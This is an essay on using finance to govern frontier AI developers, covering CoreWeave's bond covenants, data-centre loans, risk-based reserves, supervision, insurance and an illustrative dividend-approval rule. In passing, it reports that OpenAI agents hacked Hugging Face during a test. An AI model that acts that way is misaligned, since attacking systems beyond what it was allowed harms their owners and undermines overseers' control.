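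Some evidence suggests that government ownership weakens enforcement. In *When Governments Regulate Governments*, Konisky and Teodoro (2016) found that publicly owned facilities broke American clean-air and drinking-water laws more often than private ones, and that regulators were less likely to penalise them. The comparison with AI companies is imperfect, because governments owned those facilities entirely and local taxpayers would have borne any fine. The findings are more relevant to Sanders's 50% stake than to OpenAI's 5%.

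Norway's example suggests that the problem is manageable. The state owns two-thirds of the oil company Equinor, but the agency that regulates offshore safety does not manage the shares. Under Sanders's bill, the commission would similarly hold the shares while other agencies made the rules. The bill also bans using the fund to rescue a failing AI company. The conflict would be sharper in Congress, which would both spend the fund's money and write the laws that affect the fund's value.

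Private funds have the same difficulty. The OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI was worth about $130 billion at the recapitalisation. UA.News expects much of the money from Anthropic's employees and their matched donations to go to AI safety research and to groups linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its donations. Some of the people best placed to criticise Anthropic could therefore depend on its share price for funding.

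Selling the shares gradually and investing the proceeds across the whole economy would reduce the conflict in each case. The public would give up some of the gain if AI companies kept growing faster than the rest of the economy, but a regulator could order a model off the market without reducing the payments voters expected that year.

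## Loan terms that limit payouts by companies that build data centres

OpenAI's profit cap ended because the charity that benefited from it agreed to give it up. Lenders have more reason to keep their limits, since a borrower can't repay a loan with money it has paid to shareholders. They therefore usually require risky borrowers to accept a restricted-payments covenant, which limits what the company may pay shareholders while the debt is outstanding.

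Such terms matter more as AI companies borrow more. Axios' *After $86 billion IPO, SpaceX to borrow $20 billion* (2026) cites JPMorgan analysts who counted $165 billion of debt financing for large technology companies, data centres and chips in less than half of 2026, $27 billion more than in all of 2025. The strongest companies can usually borrow without a payout limit, but CoreWeave can't. It fills data centres with Nvidia chips and rents them to customers such as OpenAI. CoreWeave (2026) reported $25.1 billion of debt in March, and the total was about $47 billion by November, according to Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026).

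### A ban with many exceptions

In June 2026 CoreWeave sold bonds that pay 9.625% a year and fall due in 2032. Under its contract with the bondholders, the *9.625% Senior Notes due 2032 Indenture* (2026), CoreWeave may not "declare or pay any dividend or make any distribution", buy back its shares, repay lower-ranking debt early or make certain investments, except within the limits the contract sets out.

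The main limit is an allowance that grows over time. It relies on EBITDA, which is profit before interest, tax and the falling value of equipment and similar assets. The allowance adds up these amounts, counted from spring 2025:

- half of net income, with loss-making quarters counted as zero, or EBITDA minus 1.4 times interest and similar charges, whichever is greater
- all the money CoreWeave raises by selling shares, plus some smaller items
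- $1.55 billion, or 30% of the past year's EBITDA if that is more

Lenders accept the share-sale part because paying out new shareholders' money leaves the company with as much as it had before the sale.

CoreWeave can use the earnings part of the allowance only if it is not in default and could still, after the payout, borrow another dollar while keeping its ratio of debt to EBITDA "no greater than 6.00 to 1.00". Neither condition applies to the other parts. The bond's wording would therefore let CoreWeave sell shares and pay the proceeds to existing shareholders even while in default, although company law or its other loans might prevent this.

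Separate exceptions add to the allowance. CoreWeave may pay out $1.29 billion in total, or 25% of EBITDA if that is greater, for any reason. Each year it may also spend "6.0% of Market Capitalization" on dividends and buybacks, plus 6% of what it raised in public offerings. If its debt is no more than three times EBITDA, it may pay out any amount. The tax it pays when employees receive shares doesn't count, so the bond has the same gap as a buyback ban that excluded Alphabet's tax withholding.

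### What CoreWeave could pay out

CoreWeave lost $709 million in the third quarter of 2026 and almost $2.1 billion in the first nine months, according to dpa-AFX's *CoreWeave Reports Wider Q3 Net Loss* (2026). The net-income formula therefore gives it nothing for that period. But CoreWeave (2026) also reported adjusted EBITDA of $2,256 million and net interest of $846 million for the quarter. If those are close to the bond's own measures, the other formula gives:

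$2,256m − (1.4 × $846m) = $1,072m

The formula added over $1 billion to the amount CoreWeave is allowed to pay its shareholders for a quarter in which it made a large loss. This happened because the formula uses EBITDA, which leaves out depreciation, a real cost for a company whose chips may be obsolete in five years.

The exception based on market value works out to about $1.63 billion, which is 6% of the company's market value. The quarter's loss of $1.27 a share implies about 558 million shares, which were worth $27.2 billion at the closing price of $48.73 on 10 November.

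| Source of permission | Amount | Subject to the debt-ratio test? |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings, third quarter of 2026 only | $1.07bn | Yes |
| Private share sale in January 2026 | $2.00bn | No |
| Fixed part of the allowance | $1.55bn | No |
| General exception | $1.29bn | No |
| 6% of market value, each year | $1.63bn | No |
| Total | $7.54bn | |

CoreWeave could therefore pay out about $6.5 billion, almost a quarter of its market value, without having to pass the debt-ratio test. This assumes that it has not already used these permissions to make investments or, in the case of the share sale, to justify extra borrowing. Its older bonds and bank loans may also have stricter terms.

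It is unclear whether the company would pass the test. Its $47 billion of debt is 5.2 times its annualised third-quarter EBITDA. Earnings were lower earlier in the year, so a ratio based on the past 12 months would be higher. The result depends on which debts and earnings the bond's definitions include.

CoreWeave keeps its money to fund growth, not because of the covenant. By March 2026 the company had never declared a dividend on its ordinary shares, and it expects to spend $37–39 billion on equipment and buildings this year. The covenant would matter more if growth stopped and shareholders wanted their money back.

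### Breaking the limit, and getting permission to

If CoreWeave pays shareholders more than the bond allows, the bond's trustee (a bank that acts for the bondholders) or holders of 30% of the bonds can send it a notice giving it 60 days to fix the breach. If it fails, the trustee or holders of 30% can demand immediate repayment of the whole bond. A repayment demand on one debt can lead to demands on others, because CoreWeave also defaults on this bond if other lenders demand early repayment of at least $200 million or 5% of EBITDA, whichever is greater.

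The threat is serious, but the contract gives CoreWeave ways to avoid it. A payout that CoreWeave believed in good faith to be within the limit remains valid even if the company later corrects its accounts. CoreWeave can also exempt some subsidiaries from the restrictions. If it moves money to one of them through a permitted investment, the subsidiary may use that money to buy CoreWeave's shares without the purchase counting as CoreWeave's own.

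Holders of a majority of the bonds can waive most breaches, though not a missed payment of interest or principal. Bank loans work similarly. An amendment to one of CoreWeave's credit agreements, reproduced by Boardroom Alpha, changed a test based on the amounts customers had been billed or had paid. The borrower, the lenders who consented and the bank administering the loan all had to agree to the change.

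Lenders often have good reason to waive a breach. Suppose they are owed $100 million and could recover $70 million by forcing a default and selling the chips. If they waive the breach, they have a 90% chance of full repayment and a 10% chance of getting only $50 million later. They would recover $95 million on average, and they can also charge a fee or a higher interest rate for the waiver. A bank supervisor is supposed to consider the public when approving a dividend, but lenders have no reason to consider anyone outside the contract.

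### Data centres in a separate company

Payout limits are tighter when a company finances a data centre through a subsidiary created for the purpose. The loan is often "non-recourse", which means the lenders can claim the subsidiary's assets but generally not the parent's. They therefore control the order in which the subsidiary spends its income. Operating costs come first, then interest and principal, then any reserves the loan requires. The owner gets what is left, provided the subsidiary passes a test such as this one:

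debt-service cover = (income − operating costs) ÷ (interest and principal due)

Suppose Larkfield's data-centre subsidiary earns $10 million a quarter in rent, spends $3 million on running costs and owes lenders $5 million. Its cover, which is rent minus running costs divided by the amount owed to lenders, is 1.4. If the loan requires cover of 1.35 before any payout, Larkfield can collect the remaining $2 million. If rent falls to $9.5 million, cover drops to 1.3. The subsidiary can still pay everyone it owes, but it has to keep the remaining $1.5 million until cover returns to 1.35, which gives lenders a larger cushion before they have lost anything.

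In March 2026, a CoreWeave subsidiary of this kind, CoreWeave Compute Acquisition Co. VIII, arranged to borrow up to $8.5 billion, mainly for computing equipment. The loan terms restrict the subsidiary's dividends and buybacks and require it to hold enough cash to cover roughly the next three months of debt payments and operating expenses.

A smaller loan of $2.6 billion, which closed in August, requires cover of at least 1.35, starting no later than the end of 2026, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026). Here, falling below that ratio would break the loan's terms. CoreWeave guarantees this debt, yet pays 5.5 percentage points above the benchmark rate on it, compared with 2.25 on the floating-rate part of the March loan. The August loan relies on shorter customer contracts, which leave lenders less certain of being repaid.

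Other builders accept similar limits. TeraWulf, a bitcoin miner that moved into AI data centres, borrowed through a separate company called Flash Compute, whose bond terms limit dividends, distributions and share repurchases.

The retained cash does little to help anyone the AI systems might injure. The lenders to CoreWeave's subsidiary have first claim on substantially all of its assets, so an injured person who won a lawsuit against the subsidiary would generally be paid only after the lenders. A payout restriction meant to protect victims would need to keep the money where secured lenders could not take it first.

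### Paying more for missing a target

Loans can include goals other than repayment. In a sustainability-linked loan, the interest rate depends on whether the borrower meets environmental or social targets, and the borrower can spend the money on anything. Philips, the Dutch health-technology company, took out an early one in 2017. The rate on its €1 billion credit line moved with its score from Sustainalytics, a firm that rates companies' sustainability. Later loans more often set specific targets, such as a percentage cut in emissions by a certain year. Borrowers and banks negotiate the targets, and industry guidelines call for independent checks at least once a year and for ambitious targets.

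The penalties are usually tiny. A typical loan changes the interest rate by about 0.05 percentage points. On $8.5 billion, that is $4.25 million a year, about half of what CoreWeave now pays in interest in one day.

Loan terms are often private, so the clearest example of a missed target comes from bonds. The Italian utility Enel promised to reduce its direct emissions from power generation to 148 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour in 2023. It emitted 160 grams, after the government asked for more coal power during the gas crisis. Missing the target raised the interest rate on roughly €10 billion of bonds by 0.25 percentage points. This cost Enel around €25 million a year, compared with a 2023 profit of about €3.4 billion.

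Studies of these instruments are discouraging. In *Who Pays for Sustainability?* (2022), Kölbel and Lambillon compared sustainability-linked bonds with similar ordinary ones and found that the average issuer saved more through a lower initial interest rate than it could lose by missing its target. A company could therefore benefit financially without changing anything. *ESG Lending* (2022), by Kim, Kumar, Lee and colleagues, found that borrowers' sustainability scores tended to worsen after loans that disclosed little about their terms, while borrowers with better disclosure did not show the same decline. Companies choose whether to take such loans and how much to disclose, so disclosure may not have caused the difference.

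Britain's Financial Conduct Authority raised similar concerns in a 2023 letter to banks, citing weak incentives, easy targets and conflicts of interest. A bank that has promised to do more sustainable lending can count a loan with an easy target towards that promise, so neither the bank nor the borrower has much reason to make the target harder.

### A safety condition for data centres

A lender could write a safety condition into a data-centre loan in the same way, but a small increase in interest for failing it would probably achieve little. Blocking payouts from the subsidiary to its parent would be more effective. CoreWeave pays its own shareholders nothing, so it would lose little if a safety failure blocked its dividends. But it has large debts and benefits from any cash its subsidiaries can send it. The lenders would gain from enforcing the block, because it keeps more money where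 they can claim it. If a failure instead allowed them to demand immediate repayment, they would often prefer to waive that right.

The loan condition should cover something the data centre company controls. For example, an independent auditor could check each year whether the company's security would protect customers' models from theft, or whether the company could shut down a customer's machines quickly in an emergency. An auditor can check either of these much more easily than estimate the chance that a future model will cause a disaster.

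Controlling the developers that rent the machines would be harder. If a loan required every developer to test its models for dangerous abilities, the data-centre company would be cut off from cash when one failed to do so. The company could then insist on safety terms in its rental contracts. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, told analysts in November that the company could sell all its capacity immediately, which should help it negotiate such terms. But a large developer could rent elsewhere, and CoreWeave would be reluctant to lose it.

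Lenders would also resist any condition that might interrupt the rent an AI developer pays for a data centre. If a regulator ordered the developer to stop using a model, lenders would want it to keep paying for the idle machines. A contract that let the developer leave without paying would make a pause cheaper for the developer, but could leave the data centre company unable to repay its loan.

The larger weakness is that a majority of lenders may be able to waive a safety condition for a fee, with no say for the public. The contract could require that someone with no stake in the loan, such as the auditor or a public body, also consent to any waiver. Borrowers would accept this requirement only if the loan were cheap enough to compensate them, or if they couldn't get a better offer elsewhere.

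### When the borrower repays, or never borrows

Even a well-written condition lasts only as long as the debt. In mid-2025, Elon Musk's xAI raised $5 billion of debt. The Next Web's *SpaceX used a $20 billion bridge loan to slash Musk’s debt costs* reports interest rates of about 12% on the fixed-rate notes and 7 percentage points above the benchmark on the floating-rate part. Debt risky enough to carry such high rates normally comes with limits on payouts.

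SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. The following month, Bloomberg's *Musk's X, xAI to Repay $17.5 Billion Debt as SpaceX IPO Nears* (2026) reported that xAI and the social network X would repay all their debt. SpaceX used a $20 billion bridge loan for this, a short-term loan to cover it until it found other funding. Any payout limits in xAI's debt therefore lasted about nine months, and xAI's lenders had no reason to object because they were repaid.

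If SpaceX did not repay the bridge loan within six months, the lenders could require it to do so with money from its stock-market listing, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-SpaceX refinanced debt with stopgap $20 billion loan before IPO filing* (2026). Within days of listing, SpaceX announced a bond sale to repay the loan. It had more than $100 billion in cash by then, Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *SpaceX is raising its first-ever bond days after a record IPO* reports. A company with that much cash can get out of loan terms it dislikes by repaying the loan.

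SpaceX told investors that it expected to pay no dividends "in the foreseeable future" (Via Satellite, *SpaceX’s IPO Filing Gives First Look Into Company’s Financials*, 2026), so payments to insiders under other contracts may deserve more attention. Pau and Weinberg (2026) report that SpaceX recorded $4.5 billion of debt for a lease of AI equipment from Valor Equity Partners, whose chief executive sits on SpaceX's board. Lenders often restrict dealings with insiders because of such payments, and CoreWeave's bond has a separate section on these dealings.

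CoreWeave can't repay its 2032 bond early as cheaply. Until July 2029, it generally has to compensate holders for much of the interest they would lose. After that, it pays a premium of 4.8%, which falls to zero in 2031. Certain covenants also end if the bond reaches investment grade, so CoreWeave could gain more freedom by improving its credit, without repaying anything.

New lenders may have fewer chances to add conditions at the parent company. Its finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, expects it to borrow less than $5 billion through 2027, and Intrator expects customers' advance payments and hardware partners such as Nvidia to fund most of its spending in 2027. Customers who pay in advance could also ask for safety terms, but many of them are the AI developers that those terms would restrict.

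A developer funded mainly by shareholders, as Anthropic is, can avoid lenders' conditions. Its landlords may have to accept a safety condition to get a loan, but only the rental contract would bind the developer.

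## Proposals for capital and payout rules on frontier AI developers

No law appears to restrict a company's payouts on the grounds that it develops AI, and no bill before Congress is known to propose such a restriction. Section 815 of the defence bill would restrict payouts by some developers, but only as suppliers to the Defense Department. The closest proposal to a bank-style rule is a sketch published in 2026 by Peter Chatwell, a former investment bank trader who now works on explaining how AI models reach their answers.

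### What Congress is considering instead

AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) lists the leading proposals in early December. They include federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch" to stop a system after a breach, but not payout limits.

The most detailed text began in June as a 269-page draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would have covered developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The two then split the draft into separate bills and put the safety rules in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

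The strictest duties in that bill apply to a "very large frontier developer", defined as a company that, together with its affiliates, has had more than $5 billion of revenue and spent at least $10 billion on developing AI over the past three years. Such a company would have to hire an independent organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, to assess its safety practices. At least every six months, that organisation would report any "failure, deficiency, or material weakness" to the company and the department. The sections on definitions, rulemaking, transparency and reporting contain no limit on payouts.

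Obernolte told Saxena (2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*) that he hoped for a hearing in November and that the pieces of the package could reach the House floor in December. By late November, Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the changes include audits of developers whose AI systems help build new models. None of the reported changes concerns payouts.

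Most of these plans give someone the power to stop a model. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). A bipartisan outline for a SAFE AI Act combines civil penalties with emergency powers over dangerous models (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). On 30 November Dario Amodei published his own outline, which would let the government block unsafe models. His outline also includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*).

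Representative Pramila Jayapal wants AI companies to need a federal charter, as national banks do, and Congress would have to approve any company worth $1 billion or more. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) also describes board seats for workers and the public, quarterly safety certificates that executives sign under penalty of perjury, and a ban on cross-equity stakes. The ban might force suppliers such as Google to give up their shares in Anthropic, which would remove one route for disguised payouts. But the article does not mention dividend tests or capital minimums like those that come with a bank's charter.

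The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the new Democratic majorities to press for frontier safety laws, but considers their scope and timing uncertain while a Republican is president (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). A payout rule would have to be added to one of these bills and would face the same obstacles.

### Reserves that grow with a model's risk

Chatwell wants developers to hold a reserve against the danger that their models are misaligned with human intentions. He would set it as a percentage of token revenue, the money a developer earns from selling its models' output. (A token is a word or part of a word.) He offers three tiers as an illustration:

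| Tier | What puts a model there | Reserve, as a share of token revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised | Works in a limited field; formal proofs cover more than 80% of its outputs | 1–3% |
| General, audited | Passes standard tests and outsiders' attempts to make it misbehave; proofs cover only part of what it does | 5–10% |
| High-capability black box | Can act autonomously; nobody can verify its reasoning | 20–35% or more |

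If all of Anthropic's $16.29 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026 had fallen in the top tier, the reserve would have been $3.3–5.7 billion. This is an upper estimate at those percentages, since some revenue may not come from tokens and some models might qualify for a lower tier. Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the time, so the reserve would have been about 2.5–4.3% of that. On a full year's revenue at October's rate, the reserve would be $16–28 billion, out of roughly $250 billion held after the listing.

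Anthropic could therefore meet the requirement without changing anything, unless the rule made it lock the money away. Chatwell models his reserve on bank capital, but that capital is a source of funding that a bank can lend out. If the AI rule worked the same way, a developer could raise $28 billion from shareholders, spend it all on chips and still comply. A locked cash reserve would be more useful to victims, but the developer could not use it to pay computing bills, so it would not help the developer afford a pause.

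The reserve is meant to make safer models more profitable. Suppose a locked reserve earns 4% a year in government bonds, and shareholders could get 10% elsewhere. Every dollar in the reserve then costs them 6 cents a year:

- With a 35% reserve, $100 of annual revenue costs shareholders 0.06 × $35 = $2.10.
- With a 10% reserve, it costs them 0.06 × $10 = $0.60.

Moving a model from the top tier to the middle one saves $1.50 for every $100 of sales. A developer that expects an unverifiable model to earn $2 more on the same sales will leave it in the top tier. Chatwell expects investors to add pressure by driving down the share prices of companies whose reserves are likely to grow. He thinks his plan would make the race between developers more cautious but would not end it.

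Basing the reserve on sales also leaves out models that a developer uses only internally. These earn no token revenue, so they need no reserve however dangerous they are. The OpenAI agents that hacked the AI company Hugging Face last summer did so during a test, not while serving customers. The FRONTIER Act avoids this gap because its assessments cover internal use as well as released models.

The tiers depend on measurements that don't exist yet for general models. A developer might prove that a program meets its specification, but nobody knows how to prove that a chatbot gave good advice about a divorce. Chatwell acknowledges that proof alone does not establish alignment. He would combine it with adversarial testing and have independent researchers produce or check the scores.

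### The objection that the main harms are not financial

One reader objected that regulators make banks hold capital because banks pose direct financial risks, whereas people who worry about misaligned AI mainly fear extinction and lost livelihoods. The reader accepted that AI companies also pose financial risks, but only indirect ones. Chatwell agreed that the non-financial harms matter more, but replied that the financial side is tangible, within policymakers' control, and probably the only lever they have.

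The bills in Congress weaken the last part of his reply, because several of them would let officials or judges stop a model directly. His case is stronger if the reserve is seen as an incentive, since companies respond to costs even when money could not make up for the harm. But the incentive has to be large enough to change a decision about a model worth billions, and $1.50 on every $100 of sales probably isn't.

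Chatwell also considered fining developers for misaligned models. He thinks they would not set money aside for fines, because doing so would lower their return on equity. This objection is fair for small companies, which might be unable to pay a fine, but it matters less for a company with $250 billion in the bank.

### Regulating the company

Chatwell sorts models into tiers, but payout rules apply to companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that safety laws, too, should cover large developers rather than particular models. Their main example of model-based regulation is SB 1047, a California bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The governor vetoed it in 2024.

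The bill's threshold was based on the computing used in training, which is a poor measure of a model's ability. OpenAI's small o1-mini model could beat many frontier models at coding, yet it almost certainly fell below the threshold. Part of its ability came from the computing it used while answering, which the bill did not count. Training computing is also hard to measure. A regulator would have to decide whether to count failed training runs or the computing used to generate artificial training data, and companies could arrange their work to stay just under the threshold.

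Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest using a company's annual spending on AI research or computing as the trigger. Auditors already know how to check spending, and a company-wide law can also cover problems that no single model causes, such as an employee who sabotages safety systems. But a small developer with an efficient and dangerous model might spend too little to be covered. This hardly matters for a payout rule, because a small developer is unlikely to pay dividends.

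They point to finance and insurance as industries where American law regulates the company itself because its products change quickly. They take no position on what the law should require of a covered AI developer, so their paper supports the way companies would be selected for a payout rule, but not the rule itself.

### Officials who are already inside

Bank regulators can judge a dividend request in 30 days because their colleagues have examined the bank for years. *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, by Wills for the research organisation GovAI, proposes similar supervision for AI. Developers would have to accept supervision before training a model with more than a set amount of computing. Supervisors could read internal documents, interview staff and observe meetings. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, order changes or, in extreme cases, revoke the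 developer's licence.

Wills traces this approach to bank oversight but doesn't mention capital requirements or payouts. He warns that officials may defer too much to developers, who could later hire them for far more than the government pays. He also warns that officials may use their discretion arbitrarily, and that hackers would have good reason to attack an agency that held every developer's secrets.

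*Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, a GovAI article, argues that supervision should be used only where no other form of regulation would work, and concludes that frontier AI is one such case. Payout limits alone could not justify supervision, since fines can achieve much of the same effect. But if supervisors were already monitoring a developer's safety work, asking them to approve its payouts would add little to their job. Without supervisors, an official deciding whether to approve a dividend would have to rely on whatever information the company chose to send.

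### Can developers pay for the harm they might cause?

The largest developers can pay for ordinary accidents. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' copyright claims, and it has since raised far more than that. The FRONTIER Act's threshold for a catastrophe is a single incident that causes $1 billion of property damage, or kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. Damage of $1 billion would be 0.4% of Anthropic's money after the listing.

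No developer can pay for the harm from the disasters that AI safety researchers fear most. American regulators value each life that a safety rule saves at roughly $13 million. At that value, $250 billion covers about 19,000 deaths, while a pandemic that killed a million people would do $13 trillion of harm.

Shavell's model shows how little a payout restriction would help in such a case. Suppose a precaution would remove a one-in-a-thousand chance of the pandemic, and count only the company's cash as what it stands to lose:

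| | Most it is worth spending on the precaution |
|---|---|
| For society | 0.1% × $13tn = $13bn |
| For a developer with $250bn | 0.1% × $250bn = $250m |
| For the same developer after a $10bn dividend | 0.1% × $240bn = $240m |

Blocking the dividend increases the developer's incentive by $10 million but leaves a gap of almost $13 billion. If the possible harm were only $100 billion, the dividend would make no difference, because the developer could pay in full either way.

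A payout restriction helps victims more when a developer's assets are close to the likely harm. If a company with $3 billion might cause $2 billion of damage and wants to pay its shareholders $2 billion, blocking the payout doubles what its victims could collect, from $1 billion to $2 billion. Some mid-sized developers may be in this position, but few of them pay dividends.

Courts don't normally make a parent company pay its subsidiary's debts, so a rich group could limit what it has to pay for harm by developing its riskiest models in a subsidiary with little money. A government could address this by making the parent guarantee the subsidiary's liabilities. That would make the group's whole wealth available to pay claims, whereas a payout restriction on the subsidiary protects only the assets the subsidiary already has.

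### Insurance, shared liability and catastrophe bonds

Other remedies bring in money from outside the developer, so victims can be paid even if the company has spent everything.

**Compulsory insurance** is the most familiar proposal. An insurer that charges careless developers more gives them a reason to take more care. Shavell found in his 2005 paper that this works only if insurers can observe how careful a company is. If they can't, insurance makes the company less careful, because the insurer now pays for the harm. Insurers have little past data for pricing AI risks, and they offer little cover. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had insurance of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy put the figure much lower. Even $300 million is less than a third of the property damage threshold in the FRONTIER Act's definition of a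 catastrophe.

American nuclear plants combine insurance with shared liability. Operators must carry about $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more than that, every operator owes a share, up to roughly $160 million per reactor, which makes about $16 billion available in total. In return, the law caps what the industry has to pay.

Six AI developers that each promised $20 billion would create a pool of $120 billion to cover a disaster caused by any one of them. Careful companies would object to paying for a careless rival, but this shared liability is also the pool's main advantage. Developers can often judge each other's safety work better than officials can, and each would have a financial reason to report a dangerous competitor. Because the pool works only if members can pay what they promised, a member that could not cover its $20 billion share would not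 be allowed to pay dividends.

With a **catastrophe bond**, investors put up the money before a disaster occurs. Suppose they place $1 billion in a trust, and a developer pays them $60 million a year on top of the interest the trust earns. If a defined disaster occurs, the $1 billion goes to victims. Otherwise, investors get it back when the bond ends. The price also indicates how risky investors think a developer is, because they will demand more than $60 million a year if they become more worried.

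Insurers use catastrophe bonds mainly for hurricanes and earthquakes, for which scientists have long records. Investors in an AI bond would have to guess the odds, so they would probably charge a lot. The catastrophe-bond market was worth roughly $50–60 billion in 2025, so it could not cover a $13 trillion disaster. But for harms of a few billion dollars, a bond would protect victims much better than a blocked dividend, which stays in the company, where suppliers and lenders may also claim it.

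### An approval rule, for illustration

If Congress wanted payout limits for AI developers anyway, it could attach them to the FRONTIER Act's assessments. The rule below is an invented example that no lawmaker has proposed.

| Question | Illustrative rule |
|---|---|
| Who is covered? | Every corporate group that contains a "very large frontier developer" |
| Which payouts? | Dividends on ordinary shares, buybacks, redemptions, tender offers that the company funds, and tax it pays in cash on shares it withholds from staff |
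| What triggers it? | An evaluator reports a serious safety weakness and the company has not fixed it within 60 days; during those 60 days, payouts may not exceed their usual level |
| Who decides? | The under secretary of commerce for AI security, a post the bill would create |
| How fast? | Within 30 days of a complete request; no answer means no payout, and the company may ask a court to order a decision |
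| What about appeals? | Written reasons, a hearing within 15 days if the company asks, then a federal court; no payout meanwhile |
| When does it end? | When the evaluator confirms that the company has fixed the weakness |

A safety finding is a better trigger than a capital ratio, because a developer can have strong finances and poor security. The freeze on unusual payouts during the first 60 days stops a board from paying out the company's cash before the restriction starts. The rule exempts preferred shares, which Alphabet has used to raise equity. A disguised payout, such as an inflated contract with a shareholder, would count as a dividend if the under secretary could prove it.

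Because the restriction would apply to the whole group, Alphabet could still move money between Google and its other businesses but could not pay its own shareholders. A group would include only companies under common control. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI but does not control it, so a finding against OpenAI would not stop Microsoft's dividends.

Officials could refuse a dividend first and defend the decision in court later. Anthropic's draft bill, as described in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), reverses that order for halting models. Only the Commerce Department could seek a halt, and it would first have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. Requiring court approval beforehand makes sense when a mistake would cut off millions of users. A mistaken refusal of a dividend delays money that shareholders still own, so a court can correct it afterwards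 with little harm done.

The weakest part of the rule is the evaluator. The developer chooses and pays it, much as a water company pays the rating agencies whose grades can trigger its lock-up. If a single finding could hold up billions of dollars, developers would look for an evaluator that rarely made such findings. The FRONTIER Act includes licences and conflict-of-interest rules for evaluators, and an evaluator could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be unsafe. Having the government assign evaluators and bill developers for them would be safer still.

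### Trying the rule on Alphabet and Anthropic

Suppose an evaluator reports on 1 March that Google DeepMind's security could not stop a criminal gang from stealing a model. Alphabet has not fixed the problem by 30 April, so its June dividend of about $2.7 billion needs approval. Alphabet applies on 4 May, and the under secretary refuses on 1 June. Alphabet finishes the repairs in August and pays two dividends in September.

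Its shareholders have lost three months' use of $2.7 billion. If the money earned nothing in the meantime and the shareholders could have made 5% a year elsewhere, the delay cost them $34 million. For comparison, the FRONTIER Act would fine a developer up to $1 million per violation for each day it broke the bill's reporting rules.

| Over 91 days | Alphabet | Microsoft | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
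| Payouts held back | $2.7bn in dividends | Up to $10.6bn in dividends and buybacks | Nothing |
| Cost of the delay to shareholders | $34m | Up to $133m | Nothing |
| Cost of a fine of $1m a day | $91m | $91m | $91m |

For Alphabet, the blocked dividend would cost less than half as much as the maximum fine for one continuing violation. The embarrassment might matter more, because investors would learn that an official had found the company's security too poor to let it pay a dividend, and its market value could fall by far more than $34 million. Markets can react strongly to a cancelled dividend, as when HSBC's shares fell 9% in 2020, although HSBC's shareholders had no reason to expect the money within three months. Publishing the evaluator's finding would cause much of the same embarrassment without any payout rule.

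Anthropic's shareholders would lose nothing under the rule, because the company doesn't plan any payouts. The rule could affect its leaders if it also stopped founders and executives from selling their shares while a serious weakness remained. Anthropic's seven co-founders sold about $2 billion of shares at the listing, so a ban on such sales would have given them a strong personal reason to fix a problem first. The ban would not keep money in the company for victims, and it would also penalize founders who had argued for fixing the problem, unless it let them sell after a fixed period.

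### Would the retained money buy more computing?

The most serious objection to payout limits is that a developer may use the money it keeps to buy chips, so a rule meant to make AI safer could speed up its development.

How much a payout ban would matter depends on whether the company is short of money. Alphabet's dividend is tiny beside its capital spending, and investors have been buying its new shares, so it could already have built another $2.7 billion of data centres if it wanted them. Microsoft's payouts in the year to June 2025, however, were about two-thirds of its capital spending, so a long ban could pay for a great deal of computing. A ban would provide no cash to the developers most eager for it, because they pay no dividends.

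Supporters could propose that the government earmark the retained money for safety, but if the rule counts all safety spending, a developer could comply without spending any more on safety than it had planned. For example, a developer that already plans to spend $1 billion on safety, and has to put a $500 million dividend towards safety too, could count half of its existing budget and spend the $500 million on chips. The waiver in the defence bill has the same weakness, because a contractor can offer an investment it had already planned.

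Congress could require a developer to spend $500 million more on safety than its audited total for the previous year. The developer would then have a reason to relabel other work as safety. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, and better security protects the company's trade secrets as well as the public. An accountant could not easily decide how much of that work counts as safety spending.

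A locked account would be simpler. The company would put the blocked $500 million into government bonds, and could not spend it or pledge it to a lender. The money would go to shareholders once the evaluator confirmed that the company had fixed the weakness. If the company caused a disaster before then, victims would have first claim on the money. This answers most of the objection, since the company could not use the money to buy chips. A wealthier company may still find it easier to borrow, but the effect would be small for a group that can already borrow cheaply.

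It does nothing to speed up the repair, however. A government that wants better security still has to order better security.

### Payout limits against fines and bans

Unlike payout limits, fines work on a company that pays no dividends, but the amounts in the FRONTIER Act are too small to deter much. At October's rate, Anthropic's revenue is about $222 million a day, so a fine of $1 million a day would equal less than seven minutes of revenue. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue on providers of general-purpose models, which would be about $2.4 billion for Anthropic. A fine of that size would be a much stronger threat than a delayed dividend, and would still leave the company with plenty of money to compensate victims.

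A fine also settles the matter once paid, unless the fine grows each day, whereas a payout block lasts until the problem is fixed. For a company such as Microsoft, whose shareholders expect regular payments, a daily fine and a payout block could work well together.

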